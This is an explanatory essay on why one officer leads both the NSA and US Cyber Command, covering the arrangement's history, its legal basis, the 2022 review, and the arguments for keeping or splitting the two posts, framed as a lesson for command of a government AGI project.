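# One leader for NSA and US Cyber Command, and what it shows about command of an AGI project

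## What NSA and Cyber Command do, and how one officer came to lead both

Under the dual-hat arrangement, one officer is both director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and commander of US Cyber Command. NSA spies on foreign electronic communications and protects the US government's own. Cyber Command directs military operations in computer networks. Both are headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland, and every commander of Cyber Command since it began work in May 2010 has also run NSA. Officials, members of Congress and outside analysts have long disagreed about whether to split the roles and give each organisation its own head. Since 2016 Congress has barred a split until the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that certain conditions hold.

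Any government that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would face a similar choice. It would have to decide whether the official who gathers intelligence with the system should also command operations with it. The United States has combined these two roles for sixteen years by having one officer at a time lead both NSA and Cyber Command. In June 2026, a presidential order also gave that officer a direct part in AI policy, deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability.

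### The two organisations

NSA, founded in 1952, mainly produces signals intelligence, which is information drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It also produces the codes that secure American weapons systems and sets the standards US forces use to share information with allies, according to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*. NSA is a "combat support agency" within the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), and its analysts, linguists and engineers deploy to war zones alongside the troops they serve.

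Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that lays out the duties of the intelligence agencies, puts the director of NSA in charge of protecting "national security systems", broadly the government networks that carry classified or military information. According to NSA's summary of the order, the director answers in that role to both the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to create five mission centres within the agency, with work expected to begin in October 2026.

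Cyber Command is a combatant command, which means it directs US forces in operations and answers to the president through the secretary of defense. Most combatant commands cover a region of the world, but Cyber Command covers a type of operation. Warner, a historian who worked at the command, lists its three missions in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*: defending the military's own networks, supporting other commanders with operations in cyberspace, and defending the country against significant cyberattacks.

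The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train the people who do this work, and supply them to the command in standard teams known as the Cyber Mission Force. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the force in late 2012 at 133 teams and 6,187 posts. According to Warner, 68 of the 133 were protection teams, which guard networks, so more than half of the teams were built for defence. Another 40 were mission teams, some assigned to counter strategic attacks on the United States and others to serve regional and functional commanders. The remaining 25 were support teams. The services took until 2016 to create all the teams and until mid-2018 to bring them to full capability.

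### Title 10, Title 50 and the shared break-in

Federal statutes are arranged in numbered titles. Title 10 covers the armed forces and, broadly, the authority for military operations. Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence activities. In Congress, the armed services committees oversee the military side, and the intelligence committees oversee intelligence activities.

In *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Di Pane (2019) distinguishes the two organisations by what each may do to someone else's computer. Under Title 50, NSA may break in and collect information. It may not destroy or alter the information it finds, damage the network, or seize control of machines to cause physical destruction. Those acts need military authority under Title 10. The boundary is less strict than it sounds, because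 which title applies depends more on the operation and its purpose than on who carries it out. NSA may lend intelligence, technology and staff to a Title 10 operation, and Di Pane found no law that stops Cyber Command from conducting a Title 50 one.

Congress has also moved the boundary. The intelligence committees must be notified of any covert action the president approves, but the law exempts "traditional military activities". In August 2018, Warner notes, Congress affirmed that clandestine military operations against adversaries in cyberspace could qualify for this exemption. Cyber Command could then carry out a secret operation as an ordinary military activity.

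Spying on a network and attacking it are hard to keep apart because they begin in the same way. To get inside the network of a foreign air-defence unit, for example, American operators would look for a software flaw or a careless user, get in, and install a hidden way to return. Then they would map the network and learn which machines matter. Spies and attackers use the same tools for all of these steps. Only afterwards does their work differ, when a spy copies messages, perhaps for years, and an attacker waits for an order to shut the radar down. Keith Alexander, the first commander of Cyber Command, told Congress in 2013 that attack requires "a deep, persistent and pervasive presence on adversary networks". An intelligence agency builds that kind of presence as part of its normal work.

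Michael Hayden, who ran NSA before Alexander, went further and called defence, espionage and attack in this field "frankly indistinguishable" in their technical and operational aspects. That is a little too strong, because, as Di Pane points out, the skills needed to produce the final effect vary. Disabling a radar without disabling anything else takes specialised skill. But access and personnel do overlap. Di Pane describes employees who did intelligence work for NSA and then "flipped their hat" to carry out a military operation. The overlap also creates a conflict, because an attack can reveal the hidden access that spies are using and cause them to lose it.

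### From a planning unit to a command, 2004 to 2010

The shared leadership is older than Cyber Command. In 1998 the Defense Department set up a small task force to defend its networks and brought in NSA experts to help identify threats. Two years later the department merged the task force with the military's handful of network-attack planners. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld moved the combined unit to US Strategic Command, and in 2004 he divided it again, into Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations and Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* describes the first as the defensive component and the second as the offensive one.

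Each unit had a three-star chief who already held another job. The head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's communications, led the defensive unit, and the director of NSA led the offensive one. So when Alexander became NSA director in 2005, the job already combined spying with planning attacks, though the offensive unit was small and was under Strategic Command.

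In 2008 malicious software carried on a removable drive got into the military's classified networks. William Lynn, who became deputy secretary of defense the following year, later described it as the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. The breach exposed the weakness of having one unit that knew how intruders worked and another that guarded the networks. According to Warner, "modest operational successes" by both units also helped convince Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, that they belonged under one commander. The breach and the successes each support joining attack to defence, but they don't settle whether the person in charge of both should also run an intelligence agency.

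On 23 June 2009, Gates ordered Strategic Command to create the new headquarters and close the two older units. His order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009), named Fort Meade as the preferred location. He also proposed that the president turn the directorship of NSA into a single four-star position, "Director National Security Agency and Commander U.S. Cyber Command". The head of the Defense Information Systems Agency lost his second post. Gates added that the order did not expand Strategic Command's existing authority over military operations in cyberspace.

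The order set no end date for the joint position and no test for ending it. If the director's post fell vacant, the deputy commander of Cyber Command would lead the command and the deputy director of NSA would lead the agency until a new officer arrived. Gates evidently thought the two could run under separate heads for a while. When the joint post fell vacant in April 2025, however, one officer, Lt. Gen. William Hartman, served as acting head of both.

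Lynn had said in advance that a subordinate command like this one needed no approval from Congress, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander, according to *The Birth of US Cyber Command* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Objections came at once, and an exchange in a Washington Times article (2009) contained much of the later argument. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon official, said that the intelligence community "should not be in command of all things cyber". Kenneth deGraffenreid, a former intelligence official, replied that the new command had to be able to do both kinds of work, as circumstances required, and that its success would depend on good leadership.

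The Senate took longer to confirm Alexander than Gates had planned. This delayed Cyber Command's start from October 2009 to 21 May 2010, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010). The memorandum, written that September, recommended that Gates declare the command fully operational when it could carry out its required missions, and cited unresolved concerns.

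### A temporary measure

Those concerns help to explain why the new command relied on NSA. It inherited just over 500 posts from the two older units, and its planners expected the headquarters to need more than 900 by 2012. Adm. Michael Rogers, Alexander's successor, told Congress in 2015 that the people who set it up had cut "manning to the bone" and given up support functions to field operators quickly. NSA was close by and could supply the trained people, working tools and hidden access to foreign networks that the command lacked, and a shared boss could make sure it did.

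In *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* (2020), Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the plan as one to "incubate" Cyber Command. He recalled an early assumption that the command would separate from NSA once it had enough people, access and tools of its own, and could replace them as they wore out. By his account, hardly anyone at the time expected the close tie to prove useful in itself.

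This is a recollection from ten years later, and nothing in Gates's order confirms it, but it fits how the people involved acted. James Clapper had helped design the arrangement as undersecretary of defense for intelligence. Shortly before he left office as director of national intelligence in January 2017, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it should end. President Barack Obama had reached the same view by December 2016, when he called for each organisation to have its own dedicated leader and for the two to keep sharing capabilities. The founders' expectation means that nobody in 2009 made a considered case for a permanent joint head, though it does not prove that a split would be wise today.

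### The 2018 elevation

Until 2018 Cyber Command was part of Strategic Command, which is mainly responsible for nuclear weapons. In December 2016 Congress directed the president to make it a separate combatant command. Trump (2017) gave the order the following August and argued that the change would speed up "time-sensitive cyberspace operations" by placing them under a single commander. The change took effect on 4 May 2018, the day Gen. Paul Nakasone took over from Rogers.

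The elevation removed a layer of supervision, because the officer at Fort Meade now reported on military matters directly to the secretary of defense instead of to the head of Strategic Command. It would also have been a natural time to split the two jobs, since the command was mature, at least on paper, and its last teams reached full capability two weeks later. President Donald Trump had asked his secretary of defense, James Mattis, for recommendations on both the elevation and the split. Mattis went ahead with the elevation but, according to Warner, made no decision on the shared leadership, and Nakasone took both jobs.

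The command has gained more independence since then, mainly over money. A law of December 2021 gave its commander direct control of planning and budgeting for the Cyber Mission Force, which took full effect in the 2024 fiscal year. A year later Congress told the Defense Department to set up an office inside the command to manage the development of its operational systems. In the same law, Congress asked for a review of how far the capabilities of Cyber Command and NSA "should be joint, mutually available, integrated, or interoperable". The command was by then much larger and better funded than when Gates placed it in NSA's care, and Congress still considered it an open question how the two should divide their equipment.

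### What the law fixes

No statute requires one person to hold both posts. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* requires Cyber Command's leader to be a general or admiral whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, but it does not require this officer to lead NSA. The provision on NSA's director in the U.S. Code's *National Security Agency Act of 1959* also requires the president to appoint the director with the Senate's consent, a rule Congress added in 2014. That provision does not mention Cyber Command or military rank.

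A civilian could therefore run NSA, and the Obama administration considered appointing one. But Cyber Command's commander must be a serving four-star officer, so as long as one person holds both posts, NSA's director must be one too, even though Congress never voted to make that a rule for NSA.

Congress has come closest to acknowledging the arrangement when asking questions about it. In 2022 it ordered a study of military cyber forces that was to examine "whether or how" the duties of the two posts, "resting with a single individual", enabled each organisation. Congress thus assumed that one person held both posts, without taking a position on whether this was useful. The arrangement depends on Gates's order and on the decision of each president since to nominate the same person for both posts. The law regulates ending the arrangement much more firmly than keeping it, because in 2016 Congress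 set conditions that must be certified before it can end.

Five officers have held both posts:

- Gen. Keith Alexander, Army, 2010 to 2014 (director of NSA from 2005)
- Adm. Michael Rogers, Navy, 2014 to 2018
- Gen. Paul Nakasone, Army, 2018 to 2024
- Gen. Timothy Haugh, Air Force, February 2024 until his dismissal in April 2025
- Gen. Joshua Rudd, Army, since 20 March 2026

The Senate confirmed Rudd by 71 votes to 29, Richman (2026) reported in *Senate Confirms Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd to Lead National Security Agency*. The early holders of the post, Alexander, Rogers and Nakasone, all arrived with long experience in intelligence. Rudd had spent most of his career in special operations and joint commands, according to Defense One's *NSA, Cyber Command get a permanent leader, ending 11-month gap* (2026). He had led Special Forces units at every level from detachment to group, according to NSA's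 *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, and came to Fort Meade from being deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

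## The case for one leader

Rudd came to Fort Meade from outside the field, but he sees the job much as his predecessors Nakasone and Haugh did. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that holding both posts lets him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war". Supporters usually call the benefit "unity of effort", meaning NSA and Cyber Command work to the same priorities because the same person sets them.

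Supporters of a single leader argue from three premises. First, spies and attackers depend on the same access to foreign networks. Second, when they want to use that access in conflicting ways, someone has to choose within hours, before the opportunity passes. Third, only a person who answers for both missions will choose both quickly and fairly. If all three premises are true, one person should lead both organisations.

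### Why shared access might need a shared boss

Few people dispute that NSA's and Cyber Command's access to foreign networks overlaps. In *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*, his written answers to the Senate before his confirmation, Haugh (2023) said that each organisation gives the other some of its access. He argued that if each had its own head, each would see less of the other's work, and the risk to intelligence sources and operations would grow.

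Speed matters because the NSA and Cyber Command may be using the same point of entry into a target. Di Pane argues that a single leader can end a dispute over that entry point by deciding it himself. With two leaders, the dispute could go up to the secretary of defense and the National Security Council, and by then the target may have fixed the flaw or replaced the machine. Di Pane doesn't estimate how long this would take, and the officers who praise the arrangement's speed rarely give a figure either. Those estimates are important because the country would lose little by having two leaders if they could settle most disputes in an afternoon.

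A joint head may also prevent some disputes. Haugh said at his confirmation hearing that a single leader can consider both sides' needs "at the beginning of planning" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM Says They Should Keep*).

The claim about fairness is the most ambitious of the three. In his written answers, Haugh said that "perhaps the most critical advantage of the dual hat" is that one person is accountable for how both missions turn out, and answers to both the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence. Di Pane argues from incentives. The head of one organisation has every reason to protect its mission. A joint head damages his own agency if he approves an attack that destroys a valuable source, and holds back his own command if he protects the source, so he is more likely to look for a balance.

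Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the secretary of defense also answers for both organisations. But the joint head has time and detailed knowledge that the secretary lacks, because he follows both missions every day and doesn't have to run the rest of the armed forces. A better version of the argument is that the decision should rest with the lowest official who answers for both organisations. Answering for both gives that official a reason to weigh them evenly but doesn't guarantee that he will, and Di Pane himself lists favouritism among the concerns about the arrangement.

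Supporters also point out that the two organisations recruit from the same small pool of people. Di Pane cites testimony that an average operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training, and he fears that a split would force employees who work for both organisations to choose one. Haugh expected a split to slow the exchange of information needed to defend military networks and the companies that supply the armed forces. These are good reasons for the organisations to stay close, but two agencies with different heads can still share staff and information if both heads agree.

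### Who makes the case

Nakasone has argued for one leader the longest. He was one of Cyber Command's original architects and led both organisations for nearly six years, during which his reasons changed. In 2018, a few months into the job, he reportedly advised keeping one leader for another two years because the command still needed NSA's intelligence support. (MeriTalk was citing the Washington Post, and an NSA spokesman confirmed only that he had finished an assessment.) FedScoop's *Cyber Command and NSA still working to meet measures necessary to split* reports that by the time of the war in Ukraine, he was telling the House Intelligence Committee that the two organisations depended on each other less, for example for shared infrastructure. He still wanted one leader, and cited elections, ransomware and Ukraine as evidence that the arrangement brought "the speed and the agility and unity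 of effort".

This differs from the argument he reportedly made in 2018, that the young command still needed help. That need ends when the command matures, but if a joint head is better at running two overlapping missions, the arrangement should be permanent.

Hartman, who had spent most of the previous fifteen years on the Fort Meade campus, made the same case as acting head of both organisations on 9 April 2025, days after Haugh's dismissal. In testimony published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), he said that Cyber Command could carry out "increasingly more precise operations", and that this was "fundamentally because" the arrangement let him move with speed and unity of effort. He also said it "forces leaders across the organization to collaborate", which adds to the usual picture of the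 single leader as a referee of disputes. On this view, most of the benefit comes before any dispute reaches that leader, because people on both sides know that the same officer will judge their work.

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, then asked Hartman about National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, an order from Trump's first term that set up a process for approving offensive cyber operations. Hartman said the memorandum had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold. NSA and Cyber Command already shared a leader before the memorandum, so shared leadership can't by itself explain that increase.

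Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who heads the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, told Hartman that the arrangement was "as important today as it has ever been". The Trump administration shelved plans for a split later in 2025, and Rounds then said having one leader prevents "the creation of a silo" between the organisations, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*. His counterpart in the House, Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska, said separate commands "would create dysfunction" and harm both missions. Democrats have also supported the arrangement. In 2022 Representative Jim Langevin of Rhode Island, then a leading voice in Congress on cybersecurity, asked what problem a split was supposed to solve and said he couldn't see one.

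Gen. Dan Caine, then the nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in written answers in 2025 that the arrangement lets one person look across both organisations and gets intelligence to operators quickly. He also thought it helped with allies, since some allied agencies combine signals intelligence and cyber operations under a joint head, though he didn't name the countries. He conceded that the span of control does "place a burden on one leader". Haugh had told the Senate that the burden was manageable because each organisation has its own senior team and staff.

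Rudd's testimony differs because he had been a customer. In *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) drew on his time in the Indo-Pacific, where he had found that combining signals intelligence with military operations at speed was "a decisive advantage". He warned that a split could slow operations and pull intelligence priorities away from what operators needed, but allowed that it might help each organisation concentrate on its own work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026) noted that he had no direct experience in cyberspace. He could judge the support that reached him in the Pacific, but he would have known much less about how Fort Meade settled its internal arguments.

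### The 2022 review

In 2022, Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, commissioned a study of the arrangement, which is the closest thing to an independent test of the case for one leader. Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led the small study group. The administration saw a study as the best way to respond to Congress's repeated questions about the arrangement, according to The Record's *New review will examine NSA and Cyber Command’s ‘dual hat’ structure*.

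Dunford's three colleagues were Michael Sulmeyer, the Army's principal cyber adviser; Susan Hennessey, of the Justice Department; and Austin Long, who worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff. One of The Record's anonymous sources said that none of the three had a vested interest in the outcome. That may be true, but Sulmeyer had once advised Nakasone, whose job they were studying, and Hennessey had been an NSA lawyer.

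The group started in September 2022 and finished within weeks. It set out to weigh the benefits of the arrangement against the drawbacks, and Haugh's later account indicates that this covered the organisations' structure, budgets and oversight. Critics had long suspected that NSA's money and staff were subsidising the command. Dunford's team interviewed people at various levels, including some senators and staff from the armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers. Nakasone met the group and gave his views. Many interviewees had once opposed the arrangement but had come to see its value, according to a summary of Washington Post reporting by The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service.

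The group's four members agreed that the benefits of the arrangement outweighed the drawbacks, but they did not formally recommend keeping or ending it, according to The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*. The article cites three people familiar with the review, one of whom said the group's instructions gave it no mandate to recommend a policy.

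The report's text was still secret in March 2023, when Nakasone, who then held both posts, gave the most quoted account of it. Nakasone (2023), in *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone*, told the Senate that the report had found "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". Haugh, then Nakasone's deputy at Cyber Command and the nominee to succeed him, added detail that July. He wrote that the study had looked at past concerns about structure, budget and oversight, and had found that new agreements dealt with any ill effects by making clear who was accountable and requiring the organisations to reimburse each other.

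The only on-the-record account from outside Fort Meade comes from Nicole de Haay, a spokesperson for Haines's office. She said the review had found substantial benefits and "no significant adverse impacts" on intelligence, cyber operations or defence that would justify ending the arrangement. She added that it had identified areas for further study that could improve performance under one leader. Her statement broadly supports the favourable verdict that Nakasone reported to Congress.

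Later descriptions are firmer than the early ones. In his 2023 statement, Nakasone wrote that protecting the country in cyberspace "would be more costly and less decisive" under two leaders, but he did not attribute those words to the review. In *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh*, Haugh (2024) presented the same phrase as the review's conclusion. Caine went further in 2025 and wrote that the review had "recommended" keeping and strengthening the arrangement, although The Record reported that the group made no formal recommendation.

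There are innocent explanations. Austin, Haines and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs decided to keep the arrangement after they saw the findings, and Caine may have confused their decision with the study. Or a more senior body may have added to the work of Dunford's group of four, since Nakasone credited the report to a "Senior Steering Group" of defense and intelligence leaders. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the text of the report.

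The review's favourable expert opinion deserves some weight, because its members could question people about classified work and they agreed with one another. But the public accounts leave out most of the reasoning. They don't describe any dispute between NSA and Cyber Command that the group examined, or compare how long one leader takes to settle such a dispute with how long two would take.

### Elections and Ukraine

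Supporters also point to joint operations against Russian election interference. Before the 2018 midterms, NSA and Cyber Command set up a joint team, the Russia Small Group, which worked with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other combatant commands. Haugh was one of its leaders, and in 2020 he led Cyber Command's side of its successor, the Election Security Group. Di Pane counts the 2018 effort as a success but gives no measured result. Haugh told the Senate that between 2018 and 2022 he had seen the operations and partnerships "grow exponentially", but that growth is little evidence of their effect on Russia.

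In 2022 the two organisations again staffed a joint group, which passed information to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Nakasone reported that the midterms went from primaries to certification "without significant foreign malign influence or interference". It's hard to know how much of this was the group's doing. Haugh told Congress in 2024 that the war in Ukraine had diverted Russia's cyber forces from their work elsewhere without stopping it, so Russia may have had less attention to spare for the midterms.

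Even if the joint group does deserve the credit, its make-up suggests that much of the work didn't need a common boss. Haugh shared the leadership in 2018 and led only Cyber Command's part in 2020. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security contributed although Nakasone had no authority over either. Two separate heads could have set up the same team if both had wanted to. Unlike them, Nakasone could order both NSA and Cyber Command to take part even if one had other priorities. That would have been an advantage if either had been reluctant, but neither his testimony nor Haugh's mentions any reluctance.

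The same record can also support separate leaders, because Cyber Command's success under the shared arrangement may show that it is ready to leave it. Di Pane cites the 2018 operation and the campaign against Islamic State to show how far Cyber Command had developed and how much more it could do by itself.

Cyber Command's work in Ukraine was defensive. In December 2021, about two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, it sent a ten-person "hunt forward" team, which searches for intruders on another country's networks with that country's consent. The team grew to thirty people and sent what it learned back to both Cyber Command and the NSA. Nakasone said he found it really helpful to have people on the ground "tied back to our command and our agency". He told the Senate that the team had helped Ukraine harden its networks, and that after the invasion the command focused on protecting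 secure communications for US forces in Europe.

His statement doesn't identify a Russian attack that the team stopped. His other figures for the programme measure activity: 40 deployments to 21 countries since 2018, work on 59 networks, and more than 90 malware samples released to the public. The releases are useful to other defenders, but they don't show how much damage the missions prevented.

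Ukraine is also a poor test of the argument for a referee. The team had been invited to look for Russian intruders on Ukrainian machines, so nobody had to choose between attacking a network and continuing to spy on it, the choice that supposedly needs a referee. The mission shows that NSA benefits when Cyber Command's people share what they find, but two organisations with separate heads could agree in writing to share findings.

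A better example may be the China Outcomes Group, which the two organisations formed in 2022 to align their work on China. Haugh called it "illustrative of the value of our dual-hat command relationship". Shifting people and money to one target takes them from others, which managers resist. A joint head can impose the shift on both organisations at once, whereas two heads would have to bargain over who gives up what. But neither Haugh nor Nakasone cited a specific result from the group in their public statements to the Senate, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

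### Testimony from inside

Gavin Wilde, a former NSA and National Security Council official, told The Record that he was not surprised when Dunford's review left the arrangement unchanged. If you ask generals to "grade their own homework", he said, they tend to report that everything is working fine. The same objection applies to other defenders of the arrangement, because a split would have left each of them with only one of the two posts. Nakasone, Hartman and Haugh each held both posts when they defended the arrangement or soon afterwards, and Rudd was the nominee for both when he first defended it.

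Still, the officers who have held both posts are the best-informed witnesses, because they have had to decide the disputes, most of which are secret. They also don't always favour keeping the posts together. Rogers believed while he held both that "the right answer in the long term is to separate the two", according to The Cipher Brief, although he warned against doing it too early. And Dunford had never led either organisation, though as a retired general he might have sympathised with another general's command.

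Politicians add less independent support for a single leader than one would expect from the number who back it. Rev's transcript *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing* shows a House member opening a 2025 hearing on cyber operations by saying that the armed services committees of both chambers, and both parties, strongly opposed ending the arrangement. Those committees oversee the military side, which gets the most direct help from having NSA under the same commander. The Record found in 2022 that members of both parties on the House Intelligence Committee wanted a split.

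A more serious problem is that nobody has seen NSA and Cyber Command under separate leaders, so every witness is comparing an arrangement he knows with one he has to imagine. A log of past disputes, showing how long each took to settle and which side gave way, would be better evidence than more testimony. There is no mention in the public accounts of Dunford's group seeing one.

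## The case for two leaders

Advocates of a split give four reasons for it. Some think the combined post gives one military officer too much power, and some think the work is more than one person can do. Others argue that Cyber Command won't build its own tools while it can borrow NSA's, or that foreign governments can't tell American spying from American preparations for attack. These reasons rest on different facts, sometimes conflict, and call for different kinds of split, though they are often listed together as if they supported each other.

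### Too much power for one officer

In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That August Obama set up a five-member Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Its members were Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, and three legal scholars, Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. In December Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013), in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, made 46 recommendations, four of which dealt with NSA's leadership and duties:

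- The Senate should confirm NSA's director, civilians should be eligible for the post, and the president should seriously consider a civilian for the next vacancy.
- NSA should be a foreign intelligence organisation, and other agencies should generally take over its other missions.
- The head of Cyber Command and the director of NSA "should not be a single official".
- The Information Assurance Directorate, the part of NSA that protects government communications, should become a separate agency within the Defense Department.

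The group's reasons directly under the third of these are about military organisation. It argued that Cyber Command was created under Title 10 and so should be separate from the intelligence agencies that work under Title 50. NSA had given essential support to US Central Command in Iraq and Afghanistan without sharing a leader with it, and could support Cyber Command in the same way. The group wrote, "Standard military doctrine does not place the intelligence function in control of actual combat". It also thought a single commander was becoming a riskier choice now that Cyber Command had "grown past its initial stages".

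Earlier in the same chapter, the group explains its concern about power by warning that after another attack like those of September 11, 2001, a frightened public might accept new limits on privacy that would be hard to reverse. Its recommendations on NSA were therefore "designed in part to create checks and balances" that would make excessive surveillance harder to impose.

Clarke and colleagues argued that a change in technology supported the split. In wartime, a military intercepts enemy communications as aggressively as it can. During the Cold War this had little effect on ordinary Americans, because the Soviet Union and its allies mostly used separate networks. By 2013 people in combat zones and people in the United States were using the same phones, operating systems and encryption, so a weakness that American forces could exploit in Iraq was also a weakness at home. Someone has to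 weigh the military value of such a weakness against everyone else's security, and an officer who is also responsible for winning battles in cyberspace is likely to give the military value more weight. The group concluded that the overlap in technology supported both "greater civilian control of NSA" and its separation from Cyber Command.

Clarke and colleagues worried mainly that wartime standards would spread to peacetime surveillance. They didn't describe anything a joint head could do to Americans that a separate NSA director could not. The press described the issue more broadly. The New York Times, as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *One official will continue to direct NSA and Cyber Command*, wrote of concerns that the arrangement "concentrates too much power in the hands of a single military official".

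That omission allows the best reply, which is that a split takes no surveillance power away from anyone. The government built its database of phone records after September 11, years before Cyber Command existed, so the joint post can't have caused the abuse that led to the review. Two heads would also still answer to the same secretary of defense and president. Legal limits and stronger courts would restrain surveillance more directly, and the group recommended those too.

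A split might even make the problem worse. The Record's *Unfinished business for Trump* reported in late 2024 that some people feared a split would politicise NSA's intelligence. For example, it would create a vacancy that a president could fill with a loyalist.

Clarke and colleagues conceded that no structural reform is a perfect safeguard, and claimed only that structure can make restraint "more likely". The reply does not refute that claim, because a civilian director with no forces to command would have fewer reasons to agree when the military wanted more collection. But much of that benefit would come from having a civilian director, so a split that put another general in charge of NSA would achieve less.

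The group also wanted to divide NSA itself, because people who have found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". Its plan would have left three organisations where later advocates of a split have usually wanted two. (NSA went the other way when it reorganised in 2016, as emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) pointed out.)

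### Two jobs for one person

Di Pane reports that sceptics doubt whether one person can handle the workload of running both NSA, the largest spy agency in the world, and Cyber Command, which keeps growing.

Obama relied partly on this argument in December 2016, after a review he had ordered earlier that year. He wrote in his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (Obama, 2016) that the organisations should have separate leaders "able to devote themselves to each organization's respective mission and responsibilities". He noted that the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence agreed. He wanted to separate the two organisations in phases, so that NSA could keep supporting the command's operations during the transition.

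The president also has to find one person who suits both jobs, and the best candidate for one may not be the best for the other. Rudd's appointment is an example. Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, her testimony as the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, praised his "immense experience especially in the Indo-Pacific theater". That is a good qualification for a military commander who must prepare for a conflict with China, but a less obvious one for a director of NSA. With two posts to fill, a president could have given Rudd the command and looked for a career intelligence official to run NSA.

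The usual reply is that the joint head has deputies. Haugh made this point to the Senate, and The Record describes NSA's deputy director as responsible for much of the agency's day-to-day work. But delegation weakens the argument for a single referee, who has to know both missions well. A joint head who leaves more to his deputies knows less about each mission and becomes more like the busy secretary of defense he is supposed to spare from these disputes.

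One can also accept that the job is close to its limit and still oppose a split, on the view that the remedy for overwork is to stop adding duties. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2024), a Washington think tank, considered whether Cyber Command should take over recruiting, training and equipping cyber forces from the military services. It argued that this would "overwhelm" leaders who already had NSA to run, but also said that the joint arrangement served national security well.

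That may be hard to do. A public summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee describes CYBERCOM 2.0, an approved overhaul of how the Pentagon builds its cyber forces. The overhaul combines the commander's legal authority over those forces with the authorities of the military services, and it will probably add to the commander's work.

Neither Obama nor Di Pane supports the workload argument with an example of a decision that came late, or went wrong, because the joint head was too busy with his other job. Such a case might well be secret, but without one the argument depends on a general impression of how much one person can manage.

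### Borrowed tools

Chesney summarises another argument, that Cyber Command "will never reach full maturity" while it can fall back on NSA's tools and infrastructure. A commander who can get a working hacking tool from NSA this week has little reason to spend years and a large part of his budget developing his own. When he also runs NSA, nobody at the agency can refuse him. The command therefore keeps borrowing, and its lack of tools becomes a reason to postpone the split. If this is right, the split could be postponed indefinitely if it has to wait until the command is ready.

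Di Pane describes two related worries. The first is that when Cyber Command also uses NSA's tools, adversaries get more chances to discover them. He attributes this more to the sharing of tools than to the shared leader, so the problem would remain under two leaders if the organizations kept sharing. The second is that Cyber Command adopted NSA's caution along with its equipment. An intelligence agency must be cautious to protect its sources, and many of Cyber Command's procedures for approving operations assess risk in a similar way. Critics think this makes the command too timid to deter anyone, and hope a separate leader would give it a bolder culture.

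Some people in the intelligence agencies believe that Cyber Command "sucks resources from NSA", in the words of The Record. They think this borrowing hurts NSA, while military critics think NSA's generous help has held the command back. Both groups would like the subsidy to end. Haugh's answer is that new agreements make the organisations reimburse each other, but this doesn't give NSA back the time of its best engineers.

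A split could also disappoint NSA's defenders. Cyber Command's head must have four stars, but a military director of NSA would need only three, so the command's leader could outrank the agency's. NSA might then do worse in a dispute over staff or equipment than it does under a joint head who is accountable for its performance.

Obama's statement is hard to reconcile with the argument about borrowing. He wrote that the arrangement had been right for a "fledgling" command but that Cyber Command "has since matured". He therefore saw the command's maturity as a reason to split the leadership, whereas the argument Chesney describes is that the command can't mature without a split. Obama was also somewhat early, since some of the command's teams had not yet reached full capability. And he wanted the two organisations to "continue to leverage the shared capabilities" they had developed, which would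 have let the borrowing continue under two leaders.

The same conflict appears in the arguments of the people who were pressing him. One was that the command needed its own leader "to become a full-fledged fighting force", according to the Benton Institute's *President Obama moves to split cyberwarfare command from the NSA*, a summary of a Washington Post article.

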